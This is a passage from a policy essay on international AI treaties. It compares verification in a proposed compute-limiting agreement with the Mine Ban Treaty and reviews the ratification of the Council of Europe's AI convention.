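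Companies might adopt a standard faster than governments do. A developer that had to pass members' safety tests to sell in their markets might find it simpler to run those tests on every model. This would affect the products it sold more than systems it used only inside its own laboratories, for example to do AI research.

A partial treaty could also prepare the ground for a bigger one. Scher and colleagues list steps that governments could take now, such as locating AI chips, running trial inspections and developing chips that can report how they are being used. They think it would take two to five years to make such chips secure against a government that was secretly cheating. Middle powers could test these methods in their own data centres without waiting for the United States or China. Although such a programme would not limit the leading developers, it would give them working verification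 methods if they ever wanted an agreement.

### Why a mine ban needed few inspectors

The mine ban's negotiators could accept annual reports and occasional fact-finding missions because a government would gain very little from undetected cheating. A few thousand hidden mines would not threaten its neighbours' survival, and if the army laid them, someone would eventually step on one and expose the violation. Most governments that joined had also concluded that mines did more harm than good, so they had reason to destroy their own stocks even if another member cheated.

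Members of an AI agreement would have much less reason to trust one another than members of the Mine Ban Treaty do. A government would want proof that its rivals were complying before it stopped its own companies, because a rival that secretly continued might gain a permanent lead. Self-reporting would not be enough, since a government that was cheating could file a false report.

AI hardware, at least, is easier to find than a mine. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide because it is so large and uses so much electricity. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

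Governments have often agreed to arms control without any checks. Wan and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to classify 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The rest relied on consultation between members, on states' own reports or on independent verification. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026.

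These figures come from a two-day research event, and they count a minor nineteenth-century agreement the same as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They don't measure whether agreements without oversight failed, but they show that an AI treaty without inspectors would not break with custom. This is worrying because an AI treaty would depend heavily on inspection. The cluster munitions process that Wan and colleagues recommend does not solve this problem, because the treaty it produced relies mainly on members' own reports.

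Wan and colleagues explain the successes in two ways. They say that verification needs mutual trust, but also that the most durable systems came from rivals who had everything to lose from undetected cheating. The second explanation fits the record better. The United States and the Soviet Union barely trusted each other in 1987, when they banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles and agreed to thirteen years of inspections.

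### The MIRI draft

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is nearly the opposite of the Ottawa Process, since it starts with the two strongest states and depends on close monitoring. The table lists the draft's main limits.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
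| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval, using techniques on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Selling AI chips or the equipment to make them to non-members | Refused in most cases |

The limits on hardware and training are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Those chips could do 10^22 operations in about a week, but would be far too slow for anyone secretly aiming for 10^24. The separate limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Governments can't take back the many that developers have published, but they can prohibit large modifications to any of these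 models.

Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and place them under monitoring. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. There they could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared calculations to check that the owner had described them honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so using slow cables could make new training impractical while letting existing services continue. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does comparable work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

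Limits on computing alone would not be enough, because better methods cut the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model to about a third each year. To keep the same level of control, inspectors would have to monitor clusters as small as about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. A developer using the methods of late 2026 could probably match DeepSeek-V3, which took 3×10^24 operations to train, without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, with exceptions for specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

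Research would be the hardest part to check because a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. These measures would probably deter a company whose government wanted to enforce the rules. They would work less well against a secret government project, especially since the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews.

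The draft would give the United States and China most of the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries could join the council later. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between the two thresholds in any country that joins the agreement. A middle power would need their permission to train even a fairly modest model, and at first it would have no vote on the rules.

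Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, would also require consensus. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the whole council had agreed. As written, this rule would let either superpower block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would still watch each other, but formal inspections would be weakest in the two countries where the risk was greatest.

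An AI treaty could include Taiwan by following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

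### Leaving an AI agreement

The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty gave six months' notice, and the treaty continued without them. But if the United States or China left an AI agreement, the other would have little reason to stay.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could still act against it, using sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A small country might believe that threat, but the United States or China could keep its chips, expecting the others not to attack a nuclear-armed state.

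Scher and colleagues mention ways to make the obligation more credible. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or countries could put their main data centres on a third country's territory. Any of these might deter a sudden exit, but a government would have to give its chief rival the power to shut down a large part of its economy.

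Finke prefers a temporary agreement with an easier exit. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a non-member began building one, members would want to be free to respond before it was ready. Finke thinks the agreement would need no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. This reasoning is awkward for a treaty led by middle powers, because two outsiders would be ahead of its members from the start.

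It is also hard to say when the limits should end. Finke reviewed a range of arms and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for declaring their goals met. Members could ask a council of experts, but governments might disagree with its view of the risk. Members could instead wait for a period with few AI incidents, but a safe record with limited systems would be weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately. Companies would try to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not the danger had passed. The mine ban never needed such a test because its members meant to give up mines permanently.

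### A treaty made with the United States in the room

Governments have already tried negotiating a binding AI treaty with American participation. In 2022 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, set up a committee to write a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States took part as an observer.

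The main dispute was over private companies. An American-led effort to limit the treaty's obligations to public bodies stalled the talks in January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a text that covered companies. The European Commission opposed an automatic exemption for companies, but it also weakened the text. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission supported excluding AI developed solely for national security and defence.

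Under the compromise, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each government must also address the risks from other companies, but can do so either by applying the convention's rules or by taking other measures. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as letting states "pick and choose". Activities that protect national security are exempt. PACE, the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, called the separate approach to companies a "significant loophole". CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor saw a missed opportunity. Companies build almost all frontier AI, and its most dangerous uses may be military, so the two exceptions could exclude most of what a frontier AI treaty would need to cover.

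The concession brought in signatures. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the convention, including all five governments that had threatened to stay out, but not China. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

None of the five has ratified. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament (2026) consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to Irish Tech News. The EU is not a member, so at least two of the next three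 must come from members.

The mine ban took effect within fifteen months of its signing. The Council of Europe's AI convention has been open for 27 months and still lacks three of the five ratifications it needs. The United States did not sign the mine ban because negotiators at Oslo in 1997 refused its demands. It signed the AI convention after negotiators accepted a large part of what it wanted, but it is still not bound by that treaty. The exemption for companies may not explain the slow ratification. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the convention's rules to private companies, and it has not ratified either.
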